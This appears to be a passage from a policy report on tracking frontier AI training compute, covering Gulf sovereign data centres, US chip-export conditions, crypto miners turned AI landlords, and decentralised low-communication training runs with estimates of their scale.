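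Semafor reports that G42 screens its customers and takes detailed readings throughout its data centres. The company can use these readings to classify workloads and notice when a customer is training a very large model. However, Semafor was relaying G42's account while the company was trying to persuade Washington to sell it chips. G42 may also see less at Stargate UAE, because OpenAI and Oracle operate the machines there. As the landlord, it would still know how much power the machines used.

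Humain discloses less to outsiders. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Fifty megawatts of GB200s could perform more than 10^26 operations in about 50 to 70 days. The public doesn't know who the customer is, though Humain, Nvidia and probably the Saudi and US governments do.

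Humain belongs to a state fund, so it does not have to make a share-sale filing like the one that revealed the Colossus 1 lease. But it is raising outside money. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) covers one set of agreements. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reports that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for its data centres. Lenders and investors normally ask who will pay the rent, so the financing documents may name customers that the press releases leave out.

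Military use is harder still to trace. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target a month later. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Emirati planners want to replace the campus with smaller sites around the country, some of them underground, and put the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the plan. If it goes ahead, satellite photographs will show less of the equipment that analysts use to estimate a site's power, although the sites will still have to release their heat somewhere.

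### Conditions on American chips

The United States can see into Gulf clusters because American companies operate some of them and because Gulf companies must accept conditions to buy their own chips.

When the US and UAE governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus, they said its compute was for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). They also promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks. Semafor reports that the first approvals under the Trump administration, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle. These companies are subject to American courts wherever their machines are, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US investigators can demand customer data they hold abroad. This power helps in criminal cases but doesn't give officials a running list of who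 is training models.

Late in 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* also let two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, each buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. One full allotment could do about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It would draw about 73 megawatts, so G42's would use less than half of the campus's first 200 megawatts.

The approvals require both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS is to monitor whether they do. The government hasn't published the requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 must report every customer, only foreign ones, or just the location of its chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends making the requirements public. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, by contrast, states publicly which remote users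 an applicant must list.

G42 says a set of rules called the Regulated Technology Environment will govern the chips. According to UAE Perspectives, a website that carries the Emirati ambassador's statements, these rules include regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. An auditor who can inspect customer accounts would know much more than an outsider with a satellite photograph, but neither source says anyone will publish the audits.

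A more ambitious system would let American officials watch the clusters continuously. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that G42 is piloting a "common operating picture", which uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (a small piece of text that a language model processes). If it worked as described, the US government would see more of the computing in Abu Dhabi than it sees of the computing in any private data centre in Texas.

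Caution is warranted because the embassy is promoting the partnership and the system is voluntary. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes a US official who told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build the system as a pilot. But Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department's description of a meeting in March, at which G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea. The system also has a narrow purpose, which is to help officials find out whether anyone is using the chips in breach of American export rules. If OpenAI completed the reference run in Abu Dhabi, the system might record it, but there would be no violation to report.

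American leverage may also weaken. According to the embassy, the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 in July 2026, which lets the government and approved companies import some controlled goods without a licence. BIS attaches conditions to licences, so it could lose a convenient way to demand reports on future chips. However, the November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for some Gulf states.

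### Location, operator and chip supplier

Stargate UAE is in the United Arab Emirates, American companies operate it, and its chips come from an American designer. Each of these facts gives a government a different way to ask for records. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) focuses on location, since a state can most easily enforce its laws on its own territory.

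Researchers listed the cloud regions of three American and three Chinese hyperscale providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that customers can choose when they rent computing. The researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, but only regions in the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100.

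Besides the two leaders, 15 countries had chips suited to training, and the researchers called this group the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the older V100 chip, which is more useful for running finished models. They called the remaining countries a "Compute Desert". A Compute North government could, for example, require an audit before training began in its territory, while a Compute South government could mainly control which models ran there.

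The map counts cloud regions, not chips, and cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. It also omits other things that matter to an investigator: Google's TPUs, private clusters and government machines. Finland had no cloud region with the listed chips, which would place it in the Desert, yet it hosted LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. The UAE also had no such cloud region in 2023, so the map was a poor guide to where governments would build next.

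Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), extended the work by adding the nationalities of the data centres' owners and chip suppliers. They covered nine providers, including three from Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training. The total is larger partly because they covered more providers, so it doesn't measure growth since 2023.

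The result changes sharply when ownership is considered. Of the 33 countries, only the United States, China and a few in Europe had AI data centres run by domestic cloud companies. Most of the chips were Nvidia's, so even those European countries depended on an American supplier. The study leaves out smaller local providers, so it may understate what some countries control.

These distinctions also help to interpret the label "sovereign", which Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all use to sell products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase a country's control over its computing infrastructure and data, but often only rearrange its dependence on foreign companies. An investigator therefore still needs to ask who runs the machines and who holds the customer accounts.

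A host government can also require disclosure by law. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. Such a law covers both private and state-backed sites, regardless of who made the chips.

### China's state-backed sites

A cluster in China can have both a Chinese operator and a Chinese chip supplier, which leaves foreign governments with no company to question. The state launched a national programme in 2022 to build computing hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap power. Local governments and state-owned telecoms companies then built many of the AI data centres.

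Some cluster sizes are public because companies advertise their projects. China Mobile opened a site in Hohhot in 2024 with about 20,000 AI chips and a stated peak of 6.7 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That equals about 6,800 H100s, so the reference run would take nearly six years there. An observer who counted the chips and assumed they were H100s would overestimate the site's computing power threefold.

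State-owned companies also train models. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. It can be the developer, the owner of the compute and an arm of the state at once. The Chinese government can presumably get any record it wants from such a company. Outsiders mostly learn what the company announces, and China's filing rules apply only once the company offers a model to the public.

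Other evidence is becoming scarcer. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an OECD count in which China had 32% of the machines in the main public ranking of supercomputers, more than any other country. But Chinese operators have kept their most powerful machines out of the ranking. In late 2025 the Chinese government told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, so investigators will learn little about the newest sites from Nvidia's accounts and will need production estimates for Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' cloud map doesn't help either. One of their interviewees suspected that any smuggled chips were going into private clusters, because a public cloud company that offered them openly could lose its legal supplies from Nvidia.

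### Whether sovereign clusters reduce visibility

The public usually learns less about a cluster when a government is involved, except for research machines. How much other governments learn depends on where the chips come from. The owner of a large cluster in Texas has no federal duty to report it, but G42 has to report some information to BIS about similar chips in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE government can look as well. More officials may therefore know about a training run there than about one in Google's own data centres.

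Governments that own or sponsor clusters may have little reason to share what they know. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20–30 billion. The UAE could end up as OpenAI's host, customer and investor. The US government also has commercial and military interests in the partnership, and the two countries' militaries set up a joint AI task force in Abu Dhabi in July 2026.

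Training runs are hardest for outsiders to see when a government trains its own model. New York's law exempts governments from registering, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The host state knows everything about the run, but no law obliges it to tell anyone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still have an export licence on file if the chips are American, but foreign governments have to rely on intelligence if they are Chinese.

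When a foreign company is involved in a government cluster, its financial reports are often the best first source of information. Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia must report to American investors, and a contract in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh may be large enough to appear in their accounts even if the host government publishes nothing.

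## Cryptocurrency miners: reused chips and reused sites

Company accounts are also the main source of information about cryptocurrency miners that now house AI chips. Miners run machines that rapidly guess numbers. The first miner to guess a number that fits a cryptocurrency's rules adds the next batch of transactions to that currency's public ledger and earns new coins.

AI developers can reuse the chips from Ethereum mining and the sites from Bitcoin mining. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics cards, which can also do AI calculations, and those cards were left idle when Ethereum stopped paying for mining in September 2022. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only Bitcoin's calculation, so the chips are useless for AI, but Bitcoin mining companies have the land, power contracts and grid connections that AI developers want.

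### How many cards Ethereum left idle

Nobody counted the cards, but the network's total speed gives a rough number. The Block's *Ethereum Classic hits all-time high hash rate ahead of The Merge* (2022) put Ethereum at over 930 trillion guesses (hashes) a second shortly before the change, which its users call the Merge. The peak had come earlier. The Cryptonomist (2022) reported about 1,140 trillion in April, and Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* gives a high of 1,000 trillion. A fast gaming card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 3080, managed about 100 million a second:

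930 × 10^12 ÷ (100 × 10^6) ≈ 9.3 million cards

In 16-bit training arithmetic an RTX 3080 has a peak of 59.5 trillion operations a second, against the H100's 989 trillion:

9.3 million × 59.5 ÷ 989 ≈ 560,000 H100-equivalents

On paper, that is enough to complete the reference run in under four weeks.

The speed per card is the least certain input, because many miners used older cards. AMD's RX 580 made about 30 million guesses a second. If every miner had used it, there would have been 31 million cards, but they would have equalled only about 194,000 H100s because the RX 580 is much slower at AI arithmetic. Hashnode estimates 27–53 million cards. The upper end is probably too high, because it implies an average of under 18 million guesses a second, slower than the cards most miners used. Some of the guesses also came from machines built only for Ethereum, which couldn't have done AI work.

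Electricity use is a partial check on the card count. Neumueller, a researcher at Cambridge, estimated that Ethereum used 17.58 terawatt-hours in 2022 up to the day before the Merge, an average of about 2.85 gigawatts. Spread over 9.3 million cards, that is 306 watts each, which is plausible for an RTX 3080 and its share of the host computer. But the Cambridge estimate relies on performance data for mining devices, so it isn't fully independent of the first calculation.

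### Why the cards were no use for frontier training

An Ethereum miner's cards hardly needed to communicate. Each held its own copy of a table of about 5 GB, made its own guesses, and sent back a short message when a guess succeeded. Miners had no reason to pay for much memory or fast links, so they often attached six or more cards to one cheap computer through connectors that carried at most about 1 GB a second.

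A trillion-parameter model fits on 25 H100s but would need 200 RTX 3080s, which have 10 gigabytes of memory each. The links joining those cards would be roughly 900 times slower than the H100's. Low-communication training doesn't help here, because it reduces traffic between groups of chips but not among the cards that share one copy of the model.

The cards would also have been expensive to run. Even if they had somehow reached the 40% utilisation of a good cluster, the reference run would have needed 2.7 million RTX 3080s. These would have drawn about 870 megawatts, excluding the host computers, compared with 236 megawatts for H100s including their servers.

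Someone searching for frontier training can ignore leftover mining cards, but the cards may matter in a search for small, specialised models. About 550 of them have the same combined peak speed as the 33 H100s that could reach Executive Order 14110's biological threshold in 90 days, and a model that fits in one card's memory avoids the worst of the communication problem.

The later owners of the miners' graphics cards are mostly impossible to trace. f2pool (2022), a group through which miners combine their efforts, estimated that other currencies could support only about 20% of the cards' capacity in the longer term. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) expected miners without cheap power and efficient hardware to struggle. Many sold up, and PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that miners were dumping cards on the second-hand market and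 that many models had halved in price since January. Hashnode expected much of the hardware to go to Taiwan and China. Some owners later joined networks that pay for computing in crypto tokens.

The electricity was easier to reuse. According to DSHR's Blog (2022), miners diverted most of it to Bitcoin.

### CoreWeave's change of business

Three commodities traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. *Here's what CoreWeave's new $19 billion valuation really means* (Goldman, 2024) reports that their mining hobby grew into a business that mined Ethereum on Nvidia cards. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, and in 2019 the company took its current name and began renting out its cards for other work.

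CoreWeave built its frontier cluster with new data centre chips bought with borrowed money, not with old mining cards. It had raised $12.9 billion of debt secured on its assets by the end of 2024, according to its share-sale filing (Fortune, 2025). Its experience of buying and running Nvidia chips in bulk could carry over from mining.

CoreWeave, now a cloud company, also needed buildings, and it rented many of them from Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* points out that both companies had started in mining. CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific in 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down.

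Hosting other companies' computers has paid well for Core Scientific. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) reports that this business brought in $215.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than in the second, and that the company was billing for 485 megawatts. If those 485 megawatts exclude cooling, they could power two of the reference run's H100 clusters.

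### Bitcoin miners as landlords

*Bitcoin Miners Are Turning Into AI Landlords* (South, 2026) describes publicly listed miners that lease capacity to hyperscalers and frontier laboratories. The table shows some of the largest leases. Fluidstack, the tenant in most of them, is the private cloud company with which Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan.

| Owner and site | Contract | Tenant | AI developer | Google's guarantee |
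|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | $7.0 billion, 15 years | Fluidstack | Anthropic | All the rent |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas | $9.8 billion, 15 years | Not named | Not named | Unknown |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | $6.7 billion, 10 years | Fluidstack | Anthropic | $3.2 billion |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville, Kentucky | $19 billion, 20 years | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
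| TeraWulf joint venture, Abernathy, Texas | $9.5 billion, 25 years | Fluidstack | Described but not named | $1.3 billion |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | $9.1 billion, 20 years | Fluidstack | Not named | Part of the rent, as of 2025 |

The Lake Mariner terms come from Paul, Weiss, a law firm that worked on the deal. *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic* (Oladimeji, 2026) identifies Anthropic as Fluidstack's customer at Lake Mariner and as TeraWulf's direct tenant in Kentucky. *Cipher Digital Books First AI Lease Revenue* (Griffith, 2026) gives the new total for Barber Lake.

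IREN, another former Bitcoin miner, buys the AI chips itself. In November 2025 it announced a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing power from Nvidia GB300s in Childress, Texas. IREN is therefore a compute provider and has usage records that a landlord lacks. But Microsoft may resell the computing power, as it does with some of what it buys from CoreWeave.

A miner can't simply swap Bitcoin chips for AI chips, because Bitcoin chips can run in a shed with big fans, while AI chips need liquid cooling and fast networks. The Block's *TeraWulf's HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* puts the cost of accommodating AI chips at Lake Mariner at about $9.1 million per megawatt, and TeraWulf has put up separate buildings for them. Observers can follow that construction in satellite photographs, as they can at any other data centre.

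Some of the mining companies' AI sites were never mines. Hut 8 describes its AI sites as new developments on undeveloped land, and TeraWulf bought its Kentucky site only in February 2026. A map of old Bitcoin mines would miss both, so the companies' filings are a better place to start.

### The four companies behind River Bend

River Bend's first phase is almost exactly the size of the reference run's cluster. Its 245 megawatts of IT power would power about 169,000 H100s, enough to complete the run in 87 days. Hut 8 (2025) expected the capacity to come online by early 2027. It also put the grid supply at 330 megawatts, so anyone who mistook that figure for IT power would overestimate the number of chips by a third.

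| Company | Role | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 | Owns the site | The tenant, the lease terms and the site's power use |
| Fluidstack | Leases the building and runs the clusters | The number and type of chips and how busy they are |
| Google | Guarantees the rent | The lease terms, and the number of chips if it supplies them |
| Anthropic | Uses the compute | The workload and the finished model |

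If Anthropic carried out the reference run at River Bend, Hut 8 would see high power use for about three months. Because the building has only one customer, frequent meter readings might also show the rhythm of training. Google would learn little about the run from guaranteeing the rent.

A lender may hesitate to finance a building that depends on 15 years of rent from a young cloud company, so Google promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, explains that these promises help Google sell its TPUs in competition with Nvidia. Google's total exposure rose from $6.5 billion to as much as $44 billion in nine months. The guarantees at River Bend, Lake Mariner and Abernathy come to about $11.5 billion at most, so most of the total must relate to other leases, which are worth looking for.

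A Google guarantee is also evidence of which chips a site will use. In July 2026, it was unclear which chips Anthropic would install in Kentucky (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November, Google had guaranteed the leases there (Moadel, 2026). Google's TPUs are now the most likely choice, though the guarantee doesn't prove it. The type of chip also matters to the question of ownership, since neither Hut 8's partnership announcement nor the main text of its lease filing identifies who will own the chips at River Bend.

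A building's power capacity in megawatts is a much safer basis for estimating its compute than the value of its lease, because the rent doesn't pay for any chips. Hut 8's lease announcement specifies that rent rises by 3% a year, so $7.0 billion over 15 years means about $376 million in the first year. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent only 21,500 H100s, an eighth of what the building can power.

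### What listed miners have to disclose

American listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular financial reports. On 17 December 2025, the main text of Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) named a Fluidstack subsidiary as River Bend's tenant and Google as guarantor, but didn't mention Anthropic. Hut 8's partnership announcement, published the same day, named Anthropic and Fluidstack but not Google. An investigator needed both documents to identify all four companies.

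Hut 8 didn't have to name Anthropic. A company that reports an important contract must identify the other party, but not that party's customers, and it can redact commercially sensitive terms in the filed copy. Accounting rules require companies to disclose that a customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but not to name the customer. Hut 8 described its tenant at Beacon Point only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The phrase suggests a large, established firm rather than a young laboratory, but several hyperscalers would fit it.

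Miners often disclose more about their tenants than they have to, because an impressive tenant attracts investors. TeraWulf didn't name the company that would use the Abernathy site, but told investors that it was a worldwide AI platform developing frontier models. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025) reports that TeraWulf's shares rose by about 9% before the market opened.

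Regular reports also help show when a site was ready. Cipher earned its first AI rent in the third quarter of 2026, so it had handed over at least part of its space by then. The Block reports that TeraWulf finished a third building at Lake Mariner in early June, which activated $600 million of Google's support for Fluidstack's lease. These dates are more reliable than estimates based on when a roof was finished.

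They still don't show when training begins. Hut 8 (2026) describes its leases as "triple-net, take-or-pay", so the tenant covers taxes, insurance and upkeep, and owes rent even if the building is idle. Hut 8's revenue would look the same whether Anthropic was training a model, answering users' questions or waiting for chips.

### When the owner is private or foreign

If Hut 8 had been a private company, it wouldn't have needed to file an 8-K or publish quarterly accounts. The state agency Louisiana Economic Development would still have published its announcement, *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*, which names Fluidstack and Google. Anthropic's part might have stayed hidden until someone leaked it or Anthropic announced it.

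A site can also become harder to track when its owner sells. Oladimeji reports that TeraWulf sold its majority stake in the Abernathy venture in July 2026. TeraWulf's future accounts will include less about the site, and a private buyer wouldn't have to publish the missing information.

Foreign miners listed in New York often have lighter reporting duties. Many can file an annual report and copies of what they publish at home, without American-style quarterly accounts. A miner with no listed shares or bonds may publish nothing, so an investigator must rely on permits, photographs and chip sales. If the chips are American, the November 2026 export rule may also require a licence application, but the application won't be public.

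### Whether conversions have made training easier to see

Frontier compute has become easier for outsiders to see at sites that listed American miners own and have converted. Like other small suppliers, miners report the size and term of a big lease, and often the tenant. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's involvement from the leases at River Bend and in Kentucky before any chips were running there. They can still only guess who uses Google's similar-sized site in Omaha.

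The extra layers have made it harder to establish who is responsible for what. Fluidstack knows the most about the machines but, as a private company, publishes the least. An existing mine also already has a grid connection, so converting it may not involve the utility requests and new substations that revealed Colossus 1.

Private mines pose a more serious problem, because Bitcoin mining is good cover for AI. It uses a lot of power day and night, gives off heat and is often done in remote areas. With 8-bit arithmetic on GB200s, the reference run needs 67 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a large mine. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is typical of efficient Bitcoin machines, the same power would produce about 3.4 million trillion guesses a second. That was about 0.3% of Bitcoin's total in late 2025, so nobody looking at the network as a whole would notice it was missing.

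The owner's mining pool could notice, because pools pay members according to the guesses they contribute and so know roughly how fast each member's machines are working. The utility knows how much power the site uses. If a mine draws 67 megawatts but contributes far fewer guesses than that power should produce, someone with both records has good reason to ask what else is running there.

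## Training on pooled compute: how it works and what it exposes

Cryptocurrency miners can pool machines worldwide because those machines hardly need to communicate. Training an AI model takes far more communication, but researchers have reduced it enough for groups of chips on different continents to train one model together. Such a pool may have no owner or cloud provider that knows about the whole run. Existing pools are tiny by frontier standards, though, and most publish more about their training than any frontier laboratory does.

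### Chip marketplaces and training networks

Vast.ai, Akash and io.net are marketplaces that list chips belonging to many owners. A customer rents some of these chips for its own purposes. This is ordinary rented compute with an extra intermediary, which handles the deal but normally knows little about what the customer runs.

Training networks use chips from many owners to train one model. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Templar and Pluralis have organised training runs this way. The organiser chooses the model and the training data, and participants install its software. Templar, which belonged to Covenant AI, ran on the Bittensor network, which keeps its records on a public blockchain and pays participants in its own crypto token.

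The same chip can belong to both a marketplace and a pool. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes training runs that combine gaming cards in people's homes, machines from major cloud providers and chips from small operators on marketplaces. A marketplace's records could therefore identify some of a pool's participants, but each would look like an ordinary small customer.

Marketplaces' own chip counts need checking. io.net pays owners in tokens for connecting their chips, so people can profit by registering chips that don't exist. In April 2024 attackers altered the records describing devices on its network, soon after the company introduced a test for fake chips. Its security chief said that active connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000, partly because suppliers hadn't yet updated their software. Neither number is a reliable count of working AI chips.

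### Training with rare exchanges

In ordinary training, chips combine their results after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, combining results once over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Douillard and colleagues proposed a way around this in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

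1. Every group of chips receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, typically 500 in the original experiments, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts the parameters it started with from the ones it now has. The difference is its accumulated change.
4. The groups exchange their accumulated changes and average them.
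5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model.
6. Every group replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts again.

With the settings that worked best in the original experiments, the outer update was:

new model = old model + 0.7 × (average change + 0.9 × momentum)

Momentum is a running total of the average changes, in which each round counts 0.9 times as much as the next. It keeps the model moving in directions that successive rounds have in common. Each group also keeps private records that it uses to set the size of its next steps. Sharing these records too would have tripled the data to send without significantly improving the model.

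Exchanging results every 500 steps reduces communication 500-fold, but the copies drift apart between exchanges. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), early experiments matched ordinary training with up to eight copies. Epoch AI, however, concludes from measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. Nobody has tested the method with close to that many.

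### Making each exchange smaller

Covenant-72B, which Templar's participants trained, has 72 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a full exchange is 144 gigabytes, and at 100 megabits a second it takes over three hours:

144 × 10^9 bytes × 8 ÷ (100 × 10^6 bits per second) = 11,520 seconds ≈ 3.2 hours

If the groups compress the data a hundredfold, the exchange takes just under two minutes.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how their run achieved this. The software divided most of the accumulated change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position:

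64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

That is 146 times less than the usual 32 bits, which shrinks a whole update to about 2 gigabytes. The group stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to later updates, so small changes aren't lost.

Each group trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report this for connections limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But at those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes would take about 140 seconds, and downloading 20 groups' updates would take over ten minutes. The connections were probably faster, which would suggest that the participants were in data centres rather than at home.

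### Splitting one copy among many owners

DiLoCo also requires each group to hold the whole model. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that renting these costs about $50 an hour and points out that almost nobody could join, even though the network was open to anyone.

Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, splits the model instead. Each machine holds a few of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next machine. In Orion-100B, 16 machines, each with one Nvidia A100, together held one copy of the model. They had to communicate constantly, so the software compressed each message from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Pluralis uses a similar method and compresses messages about a hundredfold. Reducing traffic within a copy lets cards with little memory take part, including old mining cards, though they would still be slow.

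These methods use hardware less efficiently. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports that Pluralis's system processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 machine. Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed of equivalent chips in one building.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is the model attempting tasks, which separate machines can do on their own. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines attempting tasks supplied four times as much compute as those updating the model. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a small example in which 14 Macs in four countries attempted the tasks and a single B200 elsewhere updated the model. The training raised the model's score on a biomedical research task from 29% to 63%.

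This complicates workload classification. A detector monitoring one of the Macs would register a model answering questions. Only the operator of the B200 would observe activity that looked like training.

### How big the runs have been

Pools usually publish the size of the model and the amount of text they trained it on, so outsiders can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

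For each token of text, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The estimates below use the projects' published figures, and the last column compares each estimate with the reference run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | How many times larger the reference run is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
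| Consilience 40B, 2025 | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Node0-7.5B, 2025 | Pluralis | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 300,000 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Templar | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 | 18,000 |
| Pluralis-13B, 2026 | Pluralis | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | 100,000 |
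| Orion-100B, 2026 | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 760,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the scale of a training run. Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used the least compute, because Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days. Cruz calls this a test of the system, not a complete training run.

The number of machines can also be a misleading guide to how much compute a run used. Pluralis says more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards took part in its 7.5-billion-parameter run, which used about 0.35% as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B had an average of 17 groups contributing at a time, or roughly 135 B200s if each had the minimum number of GPUs.

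Even Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of the compute that triggers notification under the EU's AI Act. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly ahead of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but that they might find a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Consilience 40B scored 24.2% at the stage Lidin and colleagues tested, about what guessing would score with four answers per question.

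Some of these runs were closer to rented compute than to a pool of volunteers. Orion-100B used 48 chips from several providers in five American data centres. At one point during the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis's dashboard attributed 92% of the computing power to Pluralis and 8% to contributors. The whole network had a combined peak speed of about 29 H100s.

Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect returned to a centralised cluster for its next large project, INTELLECT-3, a bigger reinforcement learning run than INTELLECT-2. For that run, an investigator could again have looked for a cloud provider that had billed a customer for the compute.

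### Whether pools can reach the frontier

Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis is the most detailed comparison of growth in pooled and frontier training. It found that compute used in the largest pooled runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends had continued, p

ools would have caught up in about five and a half years.

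The largest runs since then suggest slower growth. Between the technical reports on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the record rose about eightfold, or close to fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would not change. Two runs aren't enough to establish a trend, but no run in the table from later in 2026 is bigger than Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth probably won't be the main obstacle, because developers can still combine several ways of reducing traffic, but it doubts that pools will collect enough chips. It compares pools with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A training network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the reference run. Even this is optimistic, because *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that Folding@home's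 speed doesn't translate directly to AI work.

The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment and sites that Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. Bitcoin chips can't train models, but the same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. So tokens can attract investment on a frontier scale. They may not do so for AI training, because a pooled run would have to compete with companies that can do the same work more cheaply in one building, and Bitcoin miners face no such competition.

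Epoch AI concludes from these two comparisons that training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster than they were, but it doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

The starting point may be lower than one of Epoch AI's figures suggests. It put the effective speed of Templar's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply much less. Each group processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps, so 17 groups got through about 200 million tokens per round:

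6 × 72 × 10^9 × 200 × 10^6 ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP per second

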